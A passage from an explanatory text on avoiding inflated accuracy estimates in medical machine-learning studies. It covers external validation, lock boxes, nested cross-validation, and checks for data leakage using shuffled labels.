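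By one estimate, only about 10% of predictive modelling studies include any external validation. *From assistant to collaborator*, a review of AI in kidney care, found it in 22 of 83 studies that used machine learning. The review counted tests on public benchmark data as external validation, but not splits by date within one hospital's dataset.

The choice of external data determines what the test can show. *Advancing the beneficial use of machine learning in health care and medicine* distinguishes data that resemble the original data, which test whether the result is reproducible, from data with different patients and practices, which test whether the model transfers.

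A fall in the score on external data is hard to interpret without a lock box. Suppose a model scores 85% in tuning and 70% at another hospital. The 15-point drop could come from inflation, a real difference between the hospitals, or both. If the model scores 78% on a lock box from the first hospital, about 7 points are probably due to inflation and 8 to the difference between hospitals. With 100 cases in each test set, though, the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so the team would need several hundred cases at each hospital to be confident of it.

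External data also wear out. A team that tests its model on five public datasets and reports the best result has tuned on them.

### Choosing between the defences

The choice depends mostly on how many cases there are and whether a program or a person makes the decisions. Hosseini and colleagues give similar advice, without the sample sizes:

| Situation | Defence |
|---|---|
| Earlier work settles every choice | Pre-register, then cross-validate on all the data |
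| Up to a few hundred cases, and a program makes the choices | Nested cross-validation |
| Up to a few hundred cases, and a person makes some of the choices | Make those from earlier studies or on blinded data, and leave the rest to nested cross-validation |
| A thousand cases or more, and a person makes some of the choices | Lock box |
| The model is meant for other places or later years | Frozen model, then external data |

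With 60 patients, a lock box of 20 would have a standard error of about 9 points and leave only 40 patients for development. Nested cross-validation tests on all 60, but the standard error is still large, at least 5 points. With 5,000 patients, a lock box of 1,000 still leaves 4,000 for development, and the researcher can make as many choices by hand on those as she likes.

The number of choices matters less with many cases. Picking the better of two equally good settings on 2,000 cases inflates the accuracy by about 0.6 points, which most readers could ignore. Hundreds of rounds of revision could inflate it too much to ignore, and a team that plans that many can combine a lock box with the Ladder, which limits what each round reveals about the validation data.

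### Rerunning everything on shuffled labels

Whichever defence a researcher uses, she can test her code by running it on labels that carry no information:

1. Shuffle the real labels among the patients, so that all the records of one patient still share a label.
2. Run the whole procedure again from the start, including feature selection, tuning and scoring.
3. Repeat this with about 20 different shuffles and average the scores.

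If the two labels are equally common, the average accuracy should be close to 50%. With 60 patients, the average of 20 runs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so an average of 60% would be clear evidence of a leak.

Shuffling labels by record instead of by patient can hide overlap between the training and test data. The depression study put pieces of each student's recording in both sets. Shuffling the 49 students' labels would reveal this fault, because a classifier that recognises individual students would still score well above chance. Shuffling the labels of the separate pieces would hide it, because two pieces from the same student would no longer always share a label.

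The check needs no new data. A researcher with a lock box can keep it closed and run the check on the development data, setting part of it aside as a mock lock box. In a blind analysis, she can use the scrambled dataset she already has. For a pre-registered analysis, she can ask a colleague to run the check before she deposits the plan.

More shuffles also give a p-value. If 4 of 999 shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. This p-value is valid even if the procedure leaks, because the shuffled scores contain the same leak, but only if the search is repeated on every shuffle. In Hosseini and colleagues' 16 runs on noise, a test that did not repeat the search gave a significant result every time. Repeating the search takes a lot of computation, about a million fits for 999 repeats of the earlier nested cross-validation example.

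A score of 50% on shuffled labels doesn't prove that the procedure is sound. A broken program that always guesses would also score 50%, so adding an artificial signal helps check that the program can find one. The shuffled-label test also misses features that give away the answer, such as a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis, because shuffling breaks the link between the feature and the label.

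A researcher also cannot correct her real score by subtracting the excess over 50%, because the same leak adds much more to a score when there is little real signal to find, as it did in Rosenblatt and colleagues' brain scans.

The check also can't repeat choices a person made by eye. If the researcher picked her window from a plot of the real labels, the program will use the same window on every shuffle. The shuffled scores will average 50%, even though the real score is too high. To detect this inflation, she needs data she hasn't plotted.
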